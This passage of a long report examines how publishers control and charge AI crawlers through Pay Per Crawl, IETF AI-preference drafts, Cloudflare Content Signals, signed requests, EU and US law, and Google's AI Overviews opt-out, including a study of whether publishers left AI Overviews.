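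Some purchases will be wasted. Pay Per Crawl records a charge when the server returns code 200, and Zhang's test of free pages found that 20.9% of responses with that code lacked the page's main content. If paid pages failed as often, a one-cent page would really cost

$0.01 ÷ (1 − 0.209) = $0.0126

Sites that sell pages have more reason to deliver them properly, so the actual waste may be lower. A program that buys automatically still needs a spending limit, because a fault that makes it request the same page repeatedly could use up the month's budget overnight.

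At low prices, setting up the system costs more than the pages. Somebody has to create the keys, sign the requests, get the crawler verified and keep the accounts. If that takes an engineer two days at a hypothetical $400 a day, setup costs more than two years of pages at the minimum price.

An audit of 400 cited pages would cost $4 at one cent per page, or $40 at ten cents. Bulk collections would cost far more. Buying the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 release would cost $2.14 million at the minimum price and $21.4 million at one cent per page, and few nonprofits could pay that every month or so. Surveys of robots.txt files would avoid these charges, because Pay Per Crawl always leaves that file free.

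### Whether payment would fund reporting

The main argument for charging is that reporting costs money and AI products use it while sending few readers back to publishers. Licence fees on the scale of News Corp's could pay for a lot of journalism, though a publisher may spend them on something else.

Per-page charges look much less promising for small sites. GPTBot fetched roughly 10,000 items from Pratt's Semantic Lab in two weeks. If OpenAI had paid one cent for each, the lab would have earned about $100. At that rate of crawling, it would earn $2,600 a year, or $260 at the minimum price. A local newspaper with that much crawler traffic couldn't hire anyone with the money. News Corp's reported deal averages about $50 million a year, as much as five billion page fetches would earn at one cent each.

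Even $2,600 is probably an overestimate. PPC Land cites Cloudflare's finding that more than half the crawling by legitimate bots goes to pages that haven't changed since the last visit. A company that had to pay for every visit would try to avoid those visits. Cloudflare's chief executive says OpenAI already pays for hints about which pages have changed (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO*). Such hints would reduce both the load on servers and a publisher's income from per-page charges. Most of Pratt's traffic also came from programs that didn't identify themselves, so their operators couldn't be billed.

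Supporters of payment can answer that small publishers should bargain together and charge AI companies for using their work in answers instead of for crawling it. A local report that thousands of AI answers rely on would then earn more than one that nobody asks about. This reply is sensible but untested, and it depends on AI companies agreeing to pay and counting uses honestly. There are also no published earnings from Pay Per Use or the RSL Collective to suggest what a small newspaper would receive.

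### Whether payment would reopen closed sources

Licences seem to open some sites, at least to the companies that pay. In July 2026, FT Strategies found that *Time* and *The Wall Street Journal*, which have licensing agreements with OpenAI, allowed its crawlers. But the Associated Press, which also has an agreement with OpenAI, disallowed GPTBot and partly restricted OpenAI's other two programs. USA Today disallowed both of Meta's AI crawlers despite a reported agreement with Meta. If the Associated Press and USA Today supply articles through a private feed instead, that feed does not give anyone else access.

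Payment can also encourage publishers to close their sites to crawlers. A publisher has to refuse crawlers that don't pay, or none of them will pay. In Peyronnet's model, a publisher earns licence income only after closing its site to them, so higher fees lead more publishers to close.

Critics worry that only the largest AI companies will be able to use some sources. This can happen even without exclusive contracts. If a publisher sells access only through negotiated deals worth millions, a fact-checking charity can't afford it, even if the publisher is willing to sell to more than one AI company. The charity can then check an assistant's answer against the article behind it only by having a person with a subscription read the article.

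Posted prices are a partial remedy. Under Pay Per Crawl's ordinary settings, a small verifier pays the same price per page as the richest AI company, a better deal than most small buyers could negotiate. But publishers don't have to post prices, and those with the most valuable archives have the most to gain from private deals.

Free access for research would help more. Pay Per Crawl already allows a site owner to let chosen crawlers in for free, and terms.txt has separate purposes for archives and research, so a site can charge a training crawler without shutting out a library. Chowdhury argues that publishers are already closing the web and a more precise tool would let them block fewer people by mistake.

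Both systems still leave the decision to each owner. A fact-checking group would have to persuade hundreds of publishers to change a setting, unless a delivery network or licensing body made free research access the default. Somebody would also have to decide who qualifies. Reddit, for example, limits its free research access to noncommercial work, which might exclude a newspaper's fact-checking desk. Companies could abuse a broad definition by collecting training data under a research label.

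Groups that already pay for subscriptions might not need a separate licence. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, argue that people who are entitled to read a page should normally be able to send an authenticated AI agent to read it. They distinguish such an agent from a bot that collects pages indiscriminately. Chowdhury's design supports this with a token that proves to the newspaper that a subscriber sent the agent, without revealing the subscriber's name.

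A hypothetical $15 monthly subscription to the *Courier* costs as much as 1,500 articles at one cent each or 150 at ten cents. A group that needs only a few *Courier* articles a month would pay less by buying them singly at either price. A subscription would suit a group that checks local claims every day, but the *Courier* could reasonably object if one subscription supplied an automated service with thousands of users. It might agree to a monthly limit on articles, so that the group's program could read what its staff can already read, but a commercial crawler couldn't get the whole archive for $15.

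## Setting and judging rules for crawlers

A publisher that can't negotiate a licence may still hope for a rule that every AI company has to follow. Engineers are drafting standards for such rules, while courts and regulators work out what existing law requires. Three questions help in judging the results:

- Does the rule separate training, live retrieval and research, so that a site can refuse one and allow the others?
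- Can anyone outside an AI company check whether the company complies?
- Who sets the signal: the author, the site's owner, or a platform that the owner happens to use?

Robots.txt does poorly on all of them. It can separate uses only where a company gives its crawlers different names. A server log can record a crawler's visit, but not what its operator did with the page. Lawenda found that the file often contains a platform's default setting rather than the site owner's decision.

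### A vocabulary for AI preferences

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes many of the internet's technical standards, including the one for robots.txt. In January 2025 it set up a working group to let sites state how AI systems may use their pages. By June the group's chairs thought it had nearly finished, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). Then a final call for agreement failed, and the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) from November describes the group as "back to square one". The official record, the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, shows that the deadline moved from August 2025 to August 2026. The group missed both deadlines. On 30 October 2026 somebody posted another proposal for a signal about AI training to the IETF mailing list.

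The September 2026 draft of the vocabulary still lacks the group's agreement. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, define three uses that a site can allow or refuse:

- AI training (`train-ai`) means using a page to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- AI use (`ai-use`) means giving a page to a generative model as input, unless the user supplied the page directly.
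- Search (`search`) covers applications that mainly select pages and send people to them. Each result must link to the original, and summaries don't count as search.

If a site states no preference about a use, its preference is unknown, and the draft sets no default. When two statements about the same page conflict, the refusal applies. A contract can override a refusal, so a licensed company may use a page in ways the public signal disallows.

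A companion draft explains where to put these labels. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, add a new kind of line to robots.txt and a matching header that a server can send with each page. The invented *Norvale Courier* might write:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /investigations/ train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
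```

The Allow and Disallow lines still set which pages a crawler may fetch, and the new lines cover what its operator may do with them afterwards. Here a crawler may fetch and index everything outside the drafts folder, but its operator may not train on any of it. Chatbots also may not use the investigations. The rule with the longest matching path applies, so the last line replaces the one above it for the investigations, and the *Courier* has to repeat its refusal of training there.

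An owner's new refusal doesn't apply to copies a crawler already holds, because the crawler follows the file as it stood when it fetched the page. The format is also case-sensitive. If the *Courier* wrote "Train-AI=n", a program that follows the draft would fail to read the line and treat all its preferences as unknown.

This improves on naming crawlers one by one because a site could refuse training by every operator in one line, without special names such as Google-Extended.

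### The dispute over retrieval and research

Training has been easier to discuss than retrieval. According to Open Future (2026), members of the IETF group split in 2025 over a broad category for giving pages to a model. The two positions "proved to be irreconcilable", and the editors kept the category. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to its minutes (IETF, 2026), but the category was back by September.

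Publishers badly want a way to refuse AI input, the use of their content in AI answers. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) record their complaints that crawling for AI answers is replacing ordinary search traffic, so small publishers are losing visitors, and that assistants damage publishers' reputations by attributing mistakes to them, such as "Frankenstein recipes" and wrong travel itineraries. Refusing training addresses neither problem. EDRLab, which develops e-book technology, expects nearly all publishers to allow search and wonders why the group spends so much time on search while leaving AI input aside.

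One participant in April replied that controlling what people do with information after publication goes against the bargain behind the open web. Others had the opposite worry, that a user could get around a site's refusal by pasting a link into a chatbot. Keller and Thomson list this as an open question. If a pasted link counts as a page the user supplied directly, `ai-use=n` wouldn't stop a reader from asking an assistant to check a particular article.

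The draft has no separate category for research, so a university that uses a language model to grade cited pages may come under the same label as a commercial chatbot. In April, some participants wanted the draft to give examples of good reasons to ignore a preference, such as academic research and accessibility, because cautious libraries and universities might otherwise obey every refusal. Others objected that the group has no mandate to write exceptions. The September draft leaves copyright exceptions unchanged and doesn't discuss when ignoring a preference is justified.

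Keller and Thomson's definition of generative models excludes models used for classification, ranking or scoring, even if the model also writes out its reasons, so a small program that only labels claims "supported" or "refuted" seems to fall outside AI use. Whether a general-purpose model doing the same job counts is less clear, since other people use that model to write text. The wording could change again. A poll in April favoured a definition of training that covered all AI models, but the September draft covers only generative ones.

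None of this makes compliance easier to check. Keller and Thomson write that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it. Their draft includes a tentative requirement that developers pass on the preferences attached to their training data when they distribute a model, which would give outsiders something to examine. But the draft doesn't identify who set a signal, and a line in robots.txt implies only that the signal came from the server.

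### Content Signals

Cloudflare introduced its own Content Signals without waiting for the IETF. They cover search, AI input and training, but have no category for research. A participant in the April meeting said the AI input category was designed to be compatible with the IETF's work. Chowdhury reports that Cloudflare has since added a signal for how much of a page an operator may use, with the levels "immediate", "reference" and "full".

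The signals about use are still requests, but Cloudflare can withdraw a bot's verified status for abusing them, which makes sites on its network more likely to block the bot. Cloudflare also refuses that status to bots that reproduce pages in full. The risk of losing verified status gives the signals more force than a robots.txt line alone. It also makes Cloudflare the judge of whether bots comply, and Cloudflare can observe fetches and published answers much more easily than training.

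Lawenda found that 81% of Czech opt-outs and 75% of Slovak ones use Cloudflare's format, mostly because of Shoptet's default settings. Those settings give an AI fact-checker permission to find a shop's page but don't specify whether it may use the page in its answers.

### Signed requests

A second IETF group is working on how crawlers identify themselves. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the kind of signature that Pay Per Crawl already uses. Each signed request includes the web address where the crawler's operator publishes its key, so any server can fetch the key and check the signature. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google.

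A valid signature proves that someone with a key published at that address signed the request, but not that the operator is honest. It also doesn't show what the operator will do with the page. Chowdhury mentions a companion draft that lets operators state a purpose, but a site would have to take that statement on trust. An operator with a bad reputation can also abandon its address and start again with another.

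Signatures would still help sites work out whose crawler visited them. A small auditor that can't afford its own block of network addresses could identify itself with a web address and a free pair of keys. But if a signature covers only the site's name, as it may, anyone who captures it can reuse it for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. To prove that a crawler opened a forbidden page, a site would need a signature that also covers the page's address.

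Signing is also voluntary. It would not have settled Cloudflare's dispute with Perplexity over undeclared crawling, because a crawler that hides its identity doesn't sign.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's objection

In June 2026 EFF, the digital-rights group, criticised both IETF efforts in an essay that Techdirt's *Scraping stories* reprints in full. EFF accepts that bots strain some sites and that publishers have reason to worry about income, but it objects to building the remedy into internet standards, which it believes should stay neutral. It argues that preference signals could become legally binding in some countries, and that signatures would let sites refuse anyone they don't recognise, including "competitors, dissidents, or anyone who hasn't paid". Researchers, archivists and startups would then lose access they have now.

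The objection to preferences is partly overstated, because a preference doesn't block anything and sites that want to block crawlers already can. A publisher that trusted AI companies to honour `train-ai=n` would have less reason to use a firewall, which stops everybody. But the drafts have no category for research, which supports EFF's worry that refusals meant for AI companies will also discourage researchers.

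EFF's argument about signatures is stronger. Once a site can easily check crawlers' identities, it can also easily refuse every crawler without an approved one, and Reuters and *Time* already use allowlists. Meunier and Major leave each site to decide how to treat unsigned requests. Nobody has measured how sites treat a valid signature from an operator they don't know. The closest evidence is mildly encouraging. In Chen and colleagues' test, sites refused an unknown research bot that named itself honestly much less often than they refused a generic downloading program.

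### The European opt-out

The EU is the main place where a preference can have legal effect. Its 2019 copyright directive has two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text or other data.

Article 4 lets anyone with lawful access to a work, including a company training a commercial model, copy it for text and data mining unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that right "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify and respect these reservations. Article 4 refers to mining in general and doesn't distinguish training from live retrieval.

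Article 3 lets research organisations, such as universities, and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries, mine works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them. Rightholders can't opt out, and these organisations and institutions may keep the copies to verify their results. Lawenda notes that contracts can't override this exception, while a website's terms may exclude the general one in Article 4. Publishers may still secure their servers, and the exception doesn't oblige them to deliver pages that their firewall blocks.

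Courts disagree about what makes a reservation machine-readable. In the best-known case, the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German nonprofit that had included one of his pictures in a training dataset. A regional court in Hamburg ruled for LAION in 2024 under Germany's research exception. It added, without needing to decide the point, that a plain-language notice might count as machine-readable. In December 2025 the appeal court called that question disputed and described the requirement as open to any technology. It also treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's, so a signal set by a business partner can sometimes count as the author's own. Germany's Federal Court of Justice scheduled a hearing for 3 September 2026 but had not ruled by October.

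In October 2024 an Amsterdam court found that a publisher's robots.txt file did not sufficiently reserve its rights against a news-monitoring service, because the file excluded only certain AI crawlers. By that reasoning, a newspaper that excludes only GPTBot and ClaudeBot may not have reserved its rights against anyone else. In December 2024 the Budapest Court of Appeal accepted robots.txt as a machine-readable objection in a case about a search engine.

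The wording of national laws adds to the confusion. Germany accepts an online reservation only in machine-readable form, Poland also requires metadata, and Slovakia does not specify a form. The same sentence in a site's terms could therefore be treated differently in Poland and Slovakia. A Hungarian court has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether Article 4 covers the training of language models, and that case was still pending in October.

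The European Commission could reduce the uncertainty by listing accepted formats. It began consulting on such a list in December 2025 but had not published one by October 2026. Sites may not use the formats that lawyers prefer. For example, the TDM Reservation Protocol was designed specifically for Article 4, but it was the main signal for at most 1.73% of the opt-outs in any country Lawenda surveyed.

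An IETF preference could also gain legal force indirectly. According to a November 2025 message on the IETF mailing list, companies that sign the EU's code of practice for AI commit to following future versions of the robots.txt protocol. The writer thought this would hardly matter if the new preferences did not count as a new version. But Illyes and Thomson's August 2026 draft would formally update the robots.txt standard if the IETF approves it. Signatories might then have to read and follow lines that the IETF treats as optional.

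If courts decide that a platform's default doesn't count as the rightholder's decision, most of the Czech and Slovak opt-outs could lose their legal effect.

### Ignoring robots.txt in the United States

Ignoring robots.txt does not appear to break US law by itself. Pattison and colleagues review three kinds of law a site might use against an unwanted program, and none makes the file binding.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorization. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the courts held that opening public pages without logging in doesn't count as unauthorized access. The legal risk is greater behind a login. In Amazon's suit against Perplexity over an AI agent, a court issued a preliminary injunction that points towards a stricter test, under which the agent needs permission from both the user and the platform. Under that test, a subscriber who sends an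 agent to read a newspaper might break the law if the newspaper has refused agents, even though the subscriber is allowed to read every article.

A site can also sue for breach of its terms of service. This works best against someone with an account. In *Meta v. Bright Data*, a court allowed scraping by a company that had not logged in.

The third option is trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with other people's property. In 2000 a court used it to stop a crawler that made up about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic. Three years later California's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by Intel over emails, because they had not harmed the company's computers. A site owner would therefore need evidence of harm, such as the outages and slow pages that Wikimedia and Pratt recorded, and would have to know whose crawler caused it.

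These laws cover how a program gets a page. Whether its operator may copy the text is a separate question of copyright law. Legislators may also change the law. EFF opposed bills against "stealth crawlers" in a July 2026 post listed by TagTeam.

### Google Search and AI Overviews

The complaint against Google is different, because publishers want Googlebot to visit. They object that to appear in Google Search, they also had to supply content for AI Overviews. Economists call this a tie, in which a firm makes its partners accept a second deal to get something they can't do without.

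Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, and the education company Chegg sued Google over this in 2025. A US district court dismissed both suits in 2026, and both companies have appealed. According to the Press Gazette headline that Liu cites, Penske's suit was dismissed because there was no formal bargain with Google. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2025.

On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, ordered Google to let publishers withhold content from its generative AI features without being penalised in search results. Sites could already stay out of Google's AI Overviews by removing the text under their search results, but the regulator cited an old Google experiment in which similarly reduced listings cut news publishers' traffic by 45%.

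Google added a setting to Search Console, its tool for managing sites in Google Search, that lets owners exclude a domain, subdomain or directory from AI Overviews, AI Mode and the AI features in Google's Discover feed. The exclusion covers all of these together and takes effect within a day or two. Google began applying the setting for some British owners on 17 June and opened it to all websites worldwide on 31 August. By March 2027 it must also offer control over single pages.

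This rule separates AI answers from ordinary search, and sites can still use Google-Extended to refuse training. Only someone who manages the site in Search Console can change the setting, so it is clear who decides. Outsiders can't see the setting, but they can check whether Google still cites the site.

### Did anyone leave?

Liu used those citations to test whether the tie had kept publishers in AI Overviews against their will. If it had, some publishers should have opted out once doing so carried no search penalty. The study compares about 22,000 sites that block at least one AI crawler with 180,000 that block none, using Google results pages for 129,057 search terms. Each term has two archived pages from before 31 August and one from after. A site that opts out should keep its rank in the ordinary results but disappear from the overview's sources.

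One known case supports this method. Zyppy, a firm that advises websites on search, excluded its own site between 1 and 29 September. Shortly before the change, Google cited the site on six of the ten overview pages where it ranked in the top ten. During the trial, Google cited it on none of seven such pages.

The finding that Google still cited more than 99.5% of 14,871 blocking sites after a week comes from a separate record of each site's 50 latest citations. The latest citation of Zyppy in that record was from 1 September, the day the site opted out.

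The results pages extend the test to 19 November. Among sites that block Google-Extended and ranked on only one page in a period, Google did not cite 62% to 64% before the change and 62% after. Among those that ranked on at least 20 pages, the uncited share was 1.3% and 0.4% in the two periods before the change, then 2.4% and 0.4% in the two periods after. The rise to 2.4% came from eight sites, six of which Google later cited again.

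These counts could miss a small number of opt-outs. If 3% of the single-page sites had opted out at random, the uncited share would have risen only from 62% to about 63%, because most of those sites would have been uncited anyway. That rise is smaller than the ordinary variation between periods. Liu therefore followed the same site on the same search term and compared its change with the change at non-blocking sites on the same results page. Zhao and Berman used this method, called difference-in-differences, to study newspapers' traffic.

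The result depends on how much weight the largest sites get, because ten sites supply 26% of the observations. One version of the analysis counts every observation equally, which gives those ten sites great influence. In the other, Liu caps each domain at the weight of 50 observations, so the result describes a typical site. The table gives changes in percentage points for sites that block Google-Extended.

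| Weighting | Change at blocking sites | Change at non-blocking sites | Simple difference | Liu's full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped | −0.6 | −2.2 | +1.6 | +1.10 |
| Uncapped | −3.7 | −1.5 | −2.2 | −2.60 |

The full estimates also adjust for each site's rank and for differences between results pages. Both estimates are statistically significant, with standard errors of 0.33 and 0.91. Someone who saw only the uncapped figure might think that blocking sites had begun to leave.

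Amazon, Reddit and PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers, account for the uncapped estimate. Without them, it is −0.23 with a standard error of 0.51, which is indistinguishable from zero. None of the three opted out. Before the change, Google cited Amazon on 60% of the pages where Amazon ranked. That share was 25% in the first week after the change and 37% in November. eBay and Home Depot, which don't block Google-Extended, fell about as far. Reddit dropped from 51% to 43% and then recovered to 52%. A site that had opted out would have fallen to zero and stayed there, so Google probably changed how it chose sources in September.

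The positive estimate doesn't mean that blocking helps a site get cited, either. Blocking sites had already been gaining slightly on the others before 31 August. When Liu allows for that trend, the capped estimate falls to +0.30, with a 95% interval from −0.86 to +1.46. Google had been citing these sites on 42.57% of the pages where they ranked, so the lower end of the interval corresponds to the withdrawal of about

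0.86 ÷ 42.57 = 2.0%

of them, beyond any withdrawals among the non-blocking sites. The data fit no withdrawal at all, or a very small one.

Eleven weeks is a short time for a publisher to test a setting, compare its traffic and get a decision from management. Nearly all the later captures date from before 14 September or after 1 November, so they would have missed a site that tried the setting for a month in between. They might also have missed an owner who excluded one small directory.

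Liu concludes that most of these sites stayed in AI Overviews for reasons other than the search penalty. That is a fair reading for the typical site, but it doesn't clear Google of the publishers' complaint. A publisher that leaves on its own loses its place to a competitor, so each may stay even if all of them would be better off leaving together. The penalty may also have kept payments down, because publishers that could not realistically leave had no bargaining power. According to trade press reports that Liu cites, Google now pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, which may be why some of the larger ones stayed.

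### What the rules change for fact-checkers and auditors

| Rule | Fact-checker | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| IETF preferences and Content Signals | Can find some pages but not give them to a model | Gets no research category, and may have to treat a grading model as AI use |
| Signed requests | Can prove its identity cheaply | Can do the same, but may face more allowlists |
| Article 4 and the AI Act | Must respect valid opt-outs when it mines pages in the EU | Must do so too, unless it qualifies under Article 3 |
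| Article 3 | Benefits only if it belongs to a research organisation | Can mine pages despite an opt-out, if it has lawful access |
| US access law | Runs little risk on public pages, more behind a login | Is in the same position, and should also keep its load low |
| Google's opt-out | Loses sources in AI Overviews but not in ordinary search | Can observe missing citations but not the setting itself |

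The line about AI use in any of these files matters most to a fact-checker. If the *Courier* adopts the robots.txt file above, a program that honours it can still find the flood-gate investigation through a search index, but can't pass the text to a generative model. The program should log the article as "found but not read" and refer it to a person to read. If the *Courier* refused only training, the check would be unaffected.

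Many fact-checkers can't rely on the EU's research exception. A university team that studies false claims probably qualifies, but a newspaper's fact-checking desk generally doesn't, even if both examine the same pages with the same software. British law, by contrast, has since 2014 let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text mining in non-commercial research.

Google's opt-out is a new reason why a good source may be missing from an AI answer, and the ordinary search results can help auditors detect it. When Reuters disappeared from AI Overviews in November, its ordinary listings kept the text under them. This fits the new setting, though Reuters has not said whether it opted out. TreasuryDirect, the US government's site for selling bonds, lost its citations and the text under its listings at the same time, which points to the older controls. An auditor who saves the ordinary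 results along with each AI answer can tell these cases apart. If a site keeps its rank and text but goes uncited on only a few searches, Google may have preferred another source.
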